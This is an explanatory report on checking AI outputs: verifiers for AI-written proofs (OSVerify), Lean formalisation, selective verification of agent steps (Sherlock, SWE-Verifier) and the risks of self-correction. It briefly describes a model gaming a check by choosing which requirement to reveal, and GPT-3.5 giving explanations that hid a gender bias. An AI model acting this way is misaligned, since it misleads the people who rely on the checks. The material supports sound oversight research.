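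*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where someone can decide whether to accept a claim without knowing how the model produced it. For instance, someone can check a conference schedule for clashes without knowing how a model drew it up.

Passing a check counts as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says in reply. Suppose a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem. If the model chooses which requirement to show, the organiser may learn nothing, because the model can pick one that the schedule meets. A translator has a similar power, because it decides which steps to write out. Rules that require every change to appear, like Theoria's,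 limit that power, but only if the judges notice when the translator breaks them.

Each extra check gives a correct answer another chance to be wrongly rejected, as with a long list of claims. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each person judged a single step of an argument. People found some of the faulty arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

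When the reason for a decision matters, a good argument for it isn't enough. In an example that Luo and colleagues take from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and 70% of the time after researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. A translator could turn any of these explanations into a clear argument, and a verifier might find nothing wrong with it. The bias appeared only when researchers compared the answers from before and after the swap.

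### Translating only some answers

A legibility tax affects every answer the model gives, including those that nobody will check. If a developer expects to check five answers in 100, training the model to be legible would make those five easier to read but could make 20 more of the 100 wrong, whereas a translator can work on just the five.

How much computation selective translation saves depends on the checker. Suppose generating an answer takes one unit of computation and translating it takes another, because the translator is about as large as the solver and writes about as much. If the checker is a very small verifier that adds almost nothing, translating every answer takes about 2 units per answer, and translating 5% of them takes an average of about 1.05. If a checker also judges 20 steps at one unit each, the totals are 22 and 2.05. The screen that selects answers for translation adds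 a little to the two lower totals. Neither Kim and Lee nor Saldivar and Slivinski tested a screen, so these figures only illustrate the possible saving.

Kim and Lee's small verifier was trained on translations, so its scores might mean little on the solver's original text, which is in a different style. To translate only some answers, a developer would have to either train the verifier on the original text as well and translate the answers it scores low, or choose answers by some other signal, such as the stakes.

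The system can also wait to translate an answer until someone asks. If it keeps the problem and the solver's text, a user who disputes the answer a month later can still get a step-by-step argument for it.

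## Searching proofs for errors piece by piece

AI models now write mathematical proofs faster than mathematicians can read them, and on hard research problems most of the proofs are wrong. Someone still has to find the mistakes, even if a translator makes the proofs easier to follow. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a Stanford University system that looks for mistakes so that experts have fewer bad proofs to read.

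OSVerify checks all the finished proofs it receives, without screening them first. It runs before an expert sees them and produces a list of specific errors.

### Proposing errors and judging them

The system works in four steps.

1. A model cuts the proof in two at a suitable point, then cuts each half again unless it is already too simple to divide. With the usual limit of two rounds, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.
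2. For each piece, a model lists possible errors. It has to quote the passage, explain what is wrong with it and explain how the error would undermine the proof.
3. A separate call judges one proposed error and labels it not real, minor or substantial. The system repeats this 16 times for each error and records the share of "substantial" votes.
4. The proof's score is the highest share that any of its errors received. If the score reaches a threshold, the system rejects the proof.

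If a proof had three proposed errors with 0, 3 and 15 "substantial" votes out of 16, its score would be 15/16. The score is the highest vote share because a single fatal error invalidates a proof.

One solution from the tests is an example of a substantial error. In the problem, a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. An ant travels from one corner of the large rectangle to the opposite corner, and each move follows a side of a small rectangle. The task is to prove that the ant must use some rectangle twice. The solution first claims that every cut runs all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. But if someone cuts a square in half horizontally and then cuts only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle. The later steps count the ant's moves between strips, so they fail too.

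Experts originally marked this solution as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined the test set and relabeled five of its 42 "valid" solutions, so even careful human readers miss such errors fairly often.

The instructions for proposing errors encourage objections when an important step lacks support. The instructions for judging those errors are much stricter, and treat wrongly failing a proof as worse than missing an error. Before accepting a counterexample, the judge has to confirm that it meets every condition of the claim. For the ant problem, the judge would have to check that no three rectangles in the divided square share a corner.

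The judge also needs instructions on how strict to be. For olympiad-style problems, a gap counts as substantial if the proof depends on the missing argument. For research problems, the instructions allow an expert's outline, so the same gap could be minor.

### Keeping the whole proof in view

OSVerify shows every worker the whole problem and solution, and uses the pieces only to direct attention. In strict factored cognition, each worker would see only one piece of the proof. The ant solution shows why seeing the whole solution helps. A worker who saw only the last quarter would find a sensible way of counting moves between strips, and one who saw only the first quarter would find a false claim but couldn't tell whether anything depended on it.

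A piece of a proof read in isolation can also look incomplete when the full proof isn't. A quarter of a proof may use a symbol that an earlier quarter defined, or stop before the conclusion. OSVerify therefore allows only the call that examines the whole proof to report that the solution leaves part of the problem unsolved.

Some separation remains, because each judgement concerns one proposed error and the judge doesn't see the other errors or votes. A long list of weak objections therefore can't make one of them seem more convincing.

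Isolation may still help find errors, provided that the judge sees the whole proof. Nie and colleagues added their judging step to an existing method that checks self-contained blocks of a proof. On one test set, the combination rejected 94.4% of invalid solutions while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. OSVerify's own search reached 84.7%.

When OSVerify rejects a proof, it gives the proof's author a quoted passage and a reason that they can dispute. When it accepts one, the record contains at most some objections that the judge dismissed. These can guide an expert to the delicate parts of the proof, but they aren't an argument that the proof is right.

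### How many proofs are left to read

Valid proofs are rare here, whereas bad outputs were rare in the earlier base-rate example, and wrongly rejecting a valid proof could lose a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the false alarm rate (the share of valid proofs that the system rejects) and then try to make the catch rate as high as possible. Such a rule is called one-sided because it strictly limits only one kind of error.

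If v is the share of proofs that are valid, D the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − v)(1 − D) / (v(1 − f))

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and ten are valid. Without a checker, experts read 100 proofs for each valid one. On research problems, voting catches 35.9% of invalid proofs at a 5% false alarm rate, which would reduce this to about 68. OSVerify catches 58.0% at the same false alarm rate, which would reduce it to about 45. Either checker would also reject one in 20 valid proofs, or about one for every 2,000 proofs the model writes.

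Most of the remaining work comes from invalid proofs. Getting down to ten readings per valid proof would require a catch rate of about 91%.

### OSVerify against repeated voting

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with two simpler methods. One asks a model to read the whole solution and accept or reject it. The other, voting, asks 16 times and rejects the solution if enough of the verdicts are against it. They used three sets of problems:

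- Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition.
- H2V has 200 solutions that AI models wrote to competition problems.
- FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to 20 research problems.

The table gives catch rates for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b when the false alarm rate may not exceed 5%.

| Test | One verdict | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained judge |
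|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The zeros arise because a single verdict wrongly rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions. A yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to accept every solution. A zero therefore doesn't mean that the single verdict never caught an invalid solution.

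With the stronger GPT-5 mini, voting caught 58.1% of the invalid solutions in Putnam100, while OSVerify caught 82.9%. On FirstProof-Eval, voting caught 42.6% and OSVerify 60.0%. The two were much closer on H2V, at 82.9% and 85.7%. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose fairly weak models to imitate a checker that can't solve the problems itself.

The test sets are small. FirstProof-Eval contains 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows one false alarm. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test solutions themselves, which a developer couldn't do in practice. The result held up well when they repeated the Putnam comparison with thresholds based on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones. Voting could not reject any solutions, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set its threshold had all 16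 votes against them.

The trained judge's results on Putnam100 are harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues trained it on 1,687 proposed errors, many of them from other Putnam solutions. The valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones, so a judge could do well partly by learning to recognise the style of an official solution. In H2V, where models wrote every solution, training made no improvement, although Nie and colleagues attribute this to errors that the system never proposed. The modest gain on FirstProof-Eval is probably a better guide to what training adds.

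### Why more votes stop helping

Voting repeats the same check many times, which measures a model's judgment more precisely but doesn't improve it. Suppose a model rejects an invalid proof 30% of the time and a valid one 40% of the time. With a few votes, either proof could score better by chance. With thousands, the rejection rates settle near 30% and 40%, and the invalid proof almost certainly scores better.

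The experiments follow this pattern. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 lowered gpt-oss-120b's catch rate on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7% and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval.

A model that reads a long proof from start to finish may never examine the claim about strips, but a model call that concentrates on the first quarter is more likely to. Splitting the proof also makes the judge's task easier, since it only has to decide whether one particular objection is right.

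Nie and colleagues measured how much easier it is to judge a proposed error than a whole solution, using the chance that the judge scores a random bad item above a random good one. Guessing would give 0.5. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors, with 15 votes in each case. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tasks involve different items. People labelled the solutions, but a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial. Another model call must also find the error before the judge can do the easier task.

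With decomposition, the catch rate also levels off, but at a higher level. Most of the benefit comes from the first two rounds of splitting, and many Putnam solutions are too short to split further. Adding judging votes eventually stops helping for the same reason as adding votes on whole proofs, though it helps for longer when the limit on false alarms is strict. With no false alarms allowed on FirstProof-Eval, increasing the votes per error from 10 to 30 raised the catch rate from 38.7% to 56.5%.

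After that, the system can improve only by proposing errors it currently overlooks. On H2V, the judge already confirmed nearly all the proposed errors that could justify a rejection, so most of the invalid solutions the system accepted had no such error on the list.

### The cost in tokens

All this takes a lot of computation. OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each H2V solution.

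| Stage | Average number of calls or votes | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the solution | 23 calls | 51,700 |
| Proposing errors | 6 calls | 43,700 |
| Judging the errors | 54 votes | 91,600 |

The judging figure is partly an estimate from a sample of 50 replies. Nie and colleagues count the input only once for all 16 votes on an error, which makes the figure lower than if the model had to reread the solution for every vote.

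Splitting the solution took more tokens than searching it for errors. A small model might do the splitting well enough, as one did in the experiments on distilling a question splitter, and that would cut the total by up to 28%.

OSVerify also did better than voting with the same token budget. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, voting caught 41.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with the trained judge 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate OSVerify's advantage, because Nie and colleagues picked its best combination of splitting and voting for each budget after seeing the results, while for voting alone they could adjust only the number of votes.

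A developer could put a cheap screen in front of OSVerify, but a screen that cleared most proofs would make little sense here because most of the proofs are bad. Each bad proof that gets through takes up an expert's time, which is likely to cost far more than 187,000 tokens.

### When small checks beat one large check

Splitting a check doesn't always improve it. Zhang and colleagues work out when a person with a fixed amount of effort should make several small checks instead of checking a whole claim at once. Suppose the person accepts the claim only if all n checks pass. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, c the chance that the person does the check correctly, and a the chance that the model supplies the details the person needs. If these are the same for every check, then

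chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

Both quantities fall as n grows, so a review can have too few checks or too many. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the review should accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. Between 2 and 11 checks are certain to meet both targets. A single check might accept too many false claims, and 12 might reject too many true ones.

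The comparison between small checks and one large check uses the claim that two matrices, or tables of numbers, multiply to give a third. The reviewer can redo the multiplication or use a random test that needs much less arithmetic. The test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. If the claimed product is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing it. Both methods get the same total effort, and the targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

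| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Full multiplication is an exact check, but the reviewer has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake, which is too high. The five tests meet both targets, although they reject true claims slightly more often.

To compare the methods in general, Zhang and colleagues assume that the chance of doing a check correctly is

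c = f × e^(−ℓ/r)

where f rises with the effort spent on the check, ℓ is the mental load of the check, and r rises with the reviewer's expertise. The reviewer is then more likely to get all n small checks right than the one large check when

ℓ_whole − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) > r × log(f_whole / (f₁ × … × fₙ))

The left side is the total load that splitting removes, and the right side is the penalty for spreading the same effort over more checks. Splitting therefore helps only if the pieces, taken together, are much easier than the whole, which they aren't if the reviewer has to reread nearly all the same background for each one.

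The small tests can easily lose their advantage. If the load of the full multiplication were half as large, the reviewer would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones. That would meet both targets and beat the small tests on true claims. More expertise can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues assumed these loads to illustrate the theory and didn't measure them in people.

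Proofs are less suited to random checks than matrices are, because a proof's error may be in only one place. If one step in 20 is wrong and the reviewer checks a random step each time, the chance q that a check misses the error is 0.95. Even a reviewer who judges every checked step correctly needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the proof below 5%, so reading all 20 steps once would be much quicker.

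OSVerify examines every part of the proof but may still miss an error. Its catch rate is an average over particular test sets and might not hold for proofs written to mislead it.

### Eleven preprints and a sign error

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with leading commercial models to review 11 OpenAI preprints. They chose papers that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics, but don't explain how they picked these 11. In each paper, OSVerify found errors that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

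The 11 papers aren't a random sample, so they don't show that most AI-written proofs fail. Nie and colleagues also don't name the papers, describe the errors or report how many other objections the experts dismissed. Since the conclusions survived, rejecting these papers outright would arguably have been a false alarm. OSVerify was useful here for proofreading, because the list of errors helped to correct the papers.

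Nie and colleagues also paired OSVerify with a system that writes proofs, and together they proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several areas of mathematics. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake. The final paper proved the conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years.

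OpenAI has released far more mathematics than experts could quickly review. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the manuscripts to an internal model. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

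About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is only weak evidence that the code prevents errors. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake could easily have occurred in that group by chance.

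### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean takes decomposition further than OSVerify does. A proof in Lean consists of very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks whether each one follows from the definitions and results it uses. The kernel doesn't need an overview of the proof, because the code has to state everything that a step depends on. This is close to strict factored cognition, but it avoids the problem of missing context that arises in ordinary language. If a sign error made a step invalid, Lean would reject the proof.

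The check is exact and usually takes little computation, but someone first has to translate the mathematics into code, and the translation can go wrong. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean certifies that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would soon be noticed, because no proof of the statement could compile. Accidentally making the statement too weak would be more dangerous. If it covered only values of n that are multiples of 4, for instance, a proof would compile but establish only a case that Fermat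 himself proved.

An expert can usually compare a short statement with the original quickly, but some statements are enormous. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's trusted library. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups.

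Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean hasn't confirmed the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem, so readers have to check what each file contains.

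Even the final check of a very large proof can take a lot of computing resources. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Xena's author to look at it. An ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A successful check also isn't an absolute guarantee, because Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof.

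Translation is becoming much easier. Liehr and colleagues had to design special workflows when they began translating their papers with AI in early 2026. By November they could offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, presents this as something any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can do. But anyone relying on the result still has to learn to read Lean statements.

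In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that translating everything as quickly as possible would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem is true, but a person can't follow an argument in 13 million lines of code. The written paper can also contain mistakes even when the code is right, because Lean checks only the code. OSVerify checks the paper itself and can find mistakes there even if the theorem is true, but it can't guarantee that a proof is correct.

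A developer who can't translate every proof could start with results that other papers use. In OpenAI's release, translation would probably have exposed the sign error in one manuscript before it spread to the two papers that relied on it.

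## Checking selected steps of an agent's work

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, builds each step on the ones before it. If it misreads a date at the start, its report may be wrong even if it does everything else correctly. Checking every step would catch such errors early, but it could take far more computation than the work itself.

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin that checks only some of an agent's steps. The researchers first measured five common kinds of verifier, their term for a model-based checker. Running one verifier on one output took up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much as running without verification.

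### Finding the steps most worth checking

In Sherlock, a language model plans a task as a set of steps and records which outputs each step needs. To find out which steps matter most, Ro and colleagues injected three kinds of fault into them and measured the effect on the final result. They took the proportions of each fault from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail.

| Fault | How they injected it | Share of faults |
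|---|---|---|
| The step does the wrong job | Change its instructions | 28.6% |
| The step lacks information | Remove some or all of the earlier history | 18.7% |
| The step does its job badly | Replace its output with a faulty one | 52.7% |

A step's vulnerability is the average change in the final result's accuracy when that step goes wrong. Across more than 15,000 runs on over 100 workflows, faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most damage, since a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable.

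Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. The rule uses only the shape of the plan, so it works on new plans. But it doesn't estimate whether a particular output is wrong, and it would give no priority to a hard calculation in the middle of a plan if that step had only one input.

A small trained model then picks a verifier for each chosen step, based on the expected gain in accuracy and the resources required. It can have the original model criticise and revise its own output, or use a larger model as the critic. It can also take the majority answer from several, have a judge compare two answers, or have several models debate.

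Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than with no verification. Verification cost 26.0% less than with AFlow, a method that adds checks to a workflow by trial-and-error search. The agent used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and one verifier used a 70-billion-parameter model. A stronger agent would probably gain less because it makes fewer mistakes to correct.

### Carrying on while the check runs

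Sherlock starts the next step before the check on the previous one finishes. Ro and colleagues found that most verifiers left more than 60% of outputs unchanged on instruction-following, coding and maths tasks, so waiting is usually unnecessary. If a check fails, the system discards everything that depended on the bad output and runs those steps again.

Suppose an agent has to work out whether a bus lane cut journey times. The plan has four 10-second steps, a check takes 25 seconds, and the budget covers checks on the first and last steps.

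1. Step 1 reads the city's report and notes the dates of the two survey periods. It wrongly puts the second period in June instead of August. It finishes at 10 seconds, and its check begins.
2. Steps 2 and 3 start immediately, using the wrong dates. One looks up journey times on the bus lane route and the other looks up times on similar routes. Both finish at 20 seconds.
3. Step 4 writes a conclusion. It finishes at 30 seconds, and its own check begins.
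4. At 35 seconds the first check fails and supplies the correct month. Sherlock discards the results of steps 2, 3 and 4, along with the unfinished check on step 4.
5. The three steps run again with the right dates and finish at 55 seconds. The final check ends at 80 seconds.

The agent would also have taken 80 seconds if it had waited for the first check before continuing, so continuing early wasted computation but no time. If step 1 had been right, continuing early would have produced the verified conclusion at 55 seconds instead of 80.

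The expected waste from running ahead is

(1 − m) × (cost of the steps run ahead + cost of their checks)

where m is the match rate, the chance that the verifier agrees with the original output. If a step costs one unit and a check costs five, the example puts eight units at risk. With a match rate of 70%, the expected waste is 2.4 units. Some verifiers had match rates of only 10–13% on tasks that involve tools, and at 10% the expected waste would be 7.2 units. Sherlock lets users limit this spending.

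Running ahead instead of waiting for each check reduced the average time to a verified result by 48.7% on a set of coding tasks, 30.6% on maths and 21.9% on instruction-following. The unverified result was ready even sooner, but checks that are still running can't protect someone who acts on it immediately.

Sherlock also has to decide whether a revised output differs enough from the original to justify a rollback. For instruction-following and tool use, it measures how much wording the two versions share. This is quick, but changing "June" to "August" alters only one word in a paragraph, so Sherlock might keep the later steps even though the verifier had found the error. For code and maths, none of the quick measures was reliable, so Sherlock defaults to a full rollback.

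### What rollback can't undo

If step 4 also emailed its conclusion to the city council, the email would go out at 30 seconds, five seconds before the first check failed. Sherlock could replace the conclusion with a better one, but the council would already have the wrong one.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets out when a step can safely run before the system knows that its input is right. At least one of these conditions must hold:

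- The step has no outside effect, as when it looks something up or writes a draft.
- A corrected rerun would replace the effect, as when it overwrites the same database entry.
- The system can hold back the effect until the check passes, as when it keeps an email in a queue.

No expected saving can justify running any other step early, because the cost calculation covers only wasted computation.

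The second condition needs care. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPECMEM* that deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. They studied agents that save time by guessing the next tool call and running it before the main model confirms it. Agents that ran only high-confidence guesses still took some wrong and irreversible actions, because an outdated guess can score as high as a correct one. Delaying every call that the developer hadn't marked as safe eliminated these actions.

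Restoring an agent's saved state doesn't solve the problem either. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory leaves the hotel booked. The paper's system makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if something goes wrong, perhaps for a fee, but it holds the email until the whole group of actions can go ahead. In tests it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones.

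That result depends on someone having classified each tool correctly. Atomix also can't hide a booking from the hotel between reservation and cancellation. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that delays irreversible effects until it can validate the whole task. If an effect must happen immediately and can't be reversed, the check has to come first, as with the permission check Anthropic built for its coding agent.

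### Comparing a coding agent's options before it acts

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) avoids rollback by checking actions before they run. At a selected step, a coding agent proposes several actions, such as different edits to a file, and a verifier picks one. The paper tests this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software, where the agent took about 46 steps per task.

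In a preliminary experiment, the model MiniMax-M2.7 was both agent and verifier. It compared five possible actions at each checked step, while another model identified which phase of the work the agent had reached.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks resolved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
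| While fixing the problem | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checking the closing phase produced the best result for the lowest extra cost, but the differences are small. The gain over the unchecked baseline was five or six tasks out of 500. Each checked setting was run once, while the baseline is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The costs also exclude the model that identified the phases. The experiment is stronger evidence against paying to check everything than for checking any particular phase.

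Checking the closing phase could still plausibly help, which fits Ro and colleagues' finding about last steps. In one task, the agent had to fix how an astronomy program reads units of measurement. In all four attempts, it found a working fix and tested it successfully. In two of them, it then left out a generated file while tidying up and submitted a version that no longer worked. Checking only the earlier fix would have missed this mistake.

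### A small verifier that decides when to check

Zou and colleagues then trained a separate verifier with 4 billion parameters. They took stronger models' solutions to 500 programming tasks and sampled alternative actions at points along those solutions. They ran each action, and GPT-5.6 scored it after seeing the result. The verifier learned to predict these scores without seeing the results, so it is itself a distilled checker.

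The verifier first scores the agent's proposed action. If the score is high, the action runs. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier chooses among them.

| Agent | Resolved without checks | Resolved with verifier | Steps checked | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.47% | 77.20% | 3.43% | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.60% | 74.27% | 3.59% | 1.13 |

These costs count the small verifier as free because it ran locally, although it has to score every proposed action. Without the extra training, the same small model reached 76.93% with MiniMax, but it triggered requests for alternatives at 12.6% of steps and raised the relative cost to 1.20. The training therefore helped mainly by making these requests less frequent.

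Checking more steps could lower the success rate. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent resolved 72.3% when a trained verifier that gave only scores intervened at about one step in 200. When the verifier chose the action at every step, the agent resolved 67.2%, slightly less than the 68.5% it resolved with no checks. The researchers suggest this happened because the verifier was trained on widely differing actions, while one agent's alternatives are often nearly identical. MiniMax also did worse when it was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and that it had to make them diverse, resolving only about 70% of tasks.

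Picking the best of several complete attempts has more potential but is harder to get right. If someone could always recognise a successful attempt among three, MiniMax would resolve 82.2% of tasks at three times the cost. When MiniMax itself chose, it resolved 75.85% at 3.5 times the cost.

An agent can also use real experiments as its slow check. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic model predicts which ideas will improve a machine-learning program, and the system tests the ones where the critic's repeated votes disagree. Testing about 30% of the ideas caught about 70% of the critic's errors.

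### Spending the money on a longer first attempt

The same computation could instead go into the first answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* compares these two uses of computation on the MATH500 problems, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its token counts include the prompt and any extra call needed to extract a final answer.

| Method | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt of up to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
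| The same, then check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| The same, then check 48% of answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| First attempt of up to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Most of the benefit of checking came from giving the model a second chance to finish, which a longer first attempt does with less compute. The shorter limit had cut off 45% of the first attempts, and checking those raised accuracy from 12% to 49%. Checking all the attempts that the model had finished lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 97.8%.

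The pattern was similar on the easier GSM8K problems. Selective checking and a longer limit were almost equally accurate, at 94.47% and 94.54%, but selective checking used 1,335 tokens per problem and the longer limit used 1,157. The longer limit also used slightly fewer tokens than the shorter one, because the model needed fewer extra calls to produce a final answer.

These results come from one small model and are measured in tokens, not time or money. A developer with a higher token limit would have fewer unfinished answers to recover, but might still want checks for the record they leave. It is unclear whether the same holds for coding agents, because Zou and colleagues compare their verifier with several other checking methods, but not with letting the agent reason more before each action.

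### How a check turns right answers wrong

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered the same small model's accuracy from 76.49% to 72.32% and more than doubled the number of tokens used. Taking the majority of five separate answers raised accuracy to 78.38% but used about five times as many tokens as one answer.

If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that a check repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

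(1 − a) × r − a × h

On CommonsenseQA, the check repaired about 8% of the wrong answers (r) and spoiled about 8% of the right ones (h). Because the model started with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones, the check spoiled about 73 answers and repaired about 22. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this effect is strongest for models that already answer most questions correctly. At 95% accuracy, a check improves accuracy only if it repairs wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

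In the CommonsenseQA check, the model was told to run at least two tests on its answer and repair the answer if any failed, so a single invented error was enough to change a correct answer. The model could also reinterpret the question. On a question about where a heifer's master lives, it replaced the right option with a wrong one during the check.

False criticism is a common cause of this damage. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science questions, five models reviewed their own answers without outside feedback. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a problem that didn't exist. Unnecessary changes to rounding and new arithmetic errors caused smaller shares.

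Agents have more ways to go wrong, because a criticism can lead them to start new searches. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes an agent that immediately gave the correct year, 1974. After a critic intervened three times, the agent searched extensively and settled on 2004. In another case, one intervention led an agent to return a line of code instead of an answer, although its reasoning was right. In the run that included both examples, interventions made 11 correct answers wrong and corrected 7 wrong ones.

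Letting a checker rewrite an answer can be especially risky. In one of Ro and colleagues' tests, a model completed 65.8% of tool-using tasks correctly without verification. When a specialised judge model read several attempts and wrote a combined answer, the score fell to 39.7%, partly because the judge often ignored the required format. The score rose to 71.4% when the same judge only chose one of the attempts.

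Developers can limit the damage from mistaken criticisms by checking each one before changing anything. OSVerify, for example, has a separate judge examine each proposed error in a proof. For code, an agent can run a test that would fail if the criticism were correct.

### Which of these checks split anything

Sherlock's planner splits the task into steps before the work begins. Its five verifiers all judge a step's output as a whole, without decomposing it. When a check fails, the record shows which step was at fault, but not necessarily which claim within it.

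Checking steps in this way also takes the plan for granted, so it won't reveal that the planner left out a necessary step.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* specifies a check with at least two separate tests, but one model call plans them, performs them and decides what to do about the results. This gives the check a little structure but doesn't isolate its steps from one another, as factored cognition would.

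One version of SWE-Verifier comes closer. It writes a checklist for the proposed action in one call, then scores each item and gives an overall score in a second call. It produced the best results for both agents. But its lead over a trained verifier that gave only a score was about one task in 500 for MiniMax and five in 500 for DeepSeek, too small to show that the checklist improved accuracy.

A checklist can still make a decision easier to inspect. In one example, an agent had to fix a program that mistook the addresses of Mercurial code repositories for Git ones. Zou and colleagues compared three verifiers, each choosing among five possible next actions:

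- The first saw only the proposed actions. It chose an edit that fixed the reported addresses but would accept malformed ones as Git.
- The second also saw the result of running each action. It chose an edit that rejected malformed addresses, but also rejected some valid GitHub ones.
- The third saw the results and wrote a checklist, which included preserving addresses that already worked. It gave both edits low marks on that item and chose to rerun the reported cases before changing anything.

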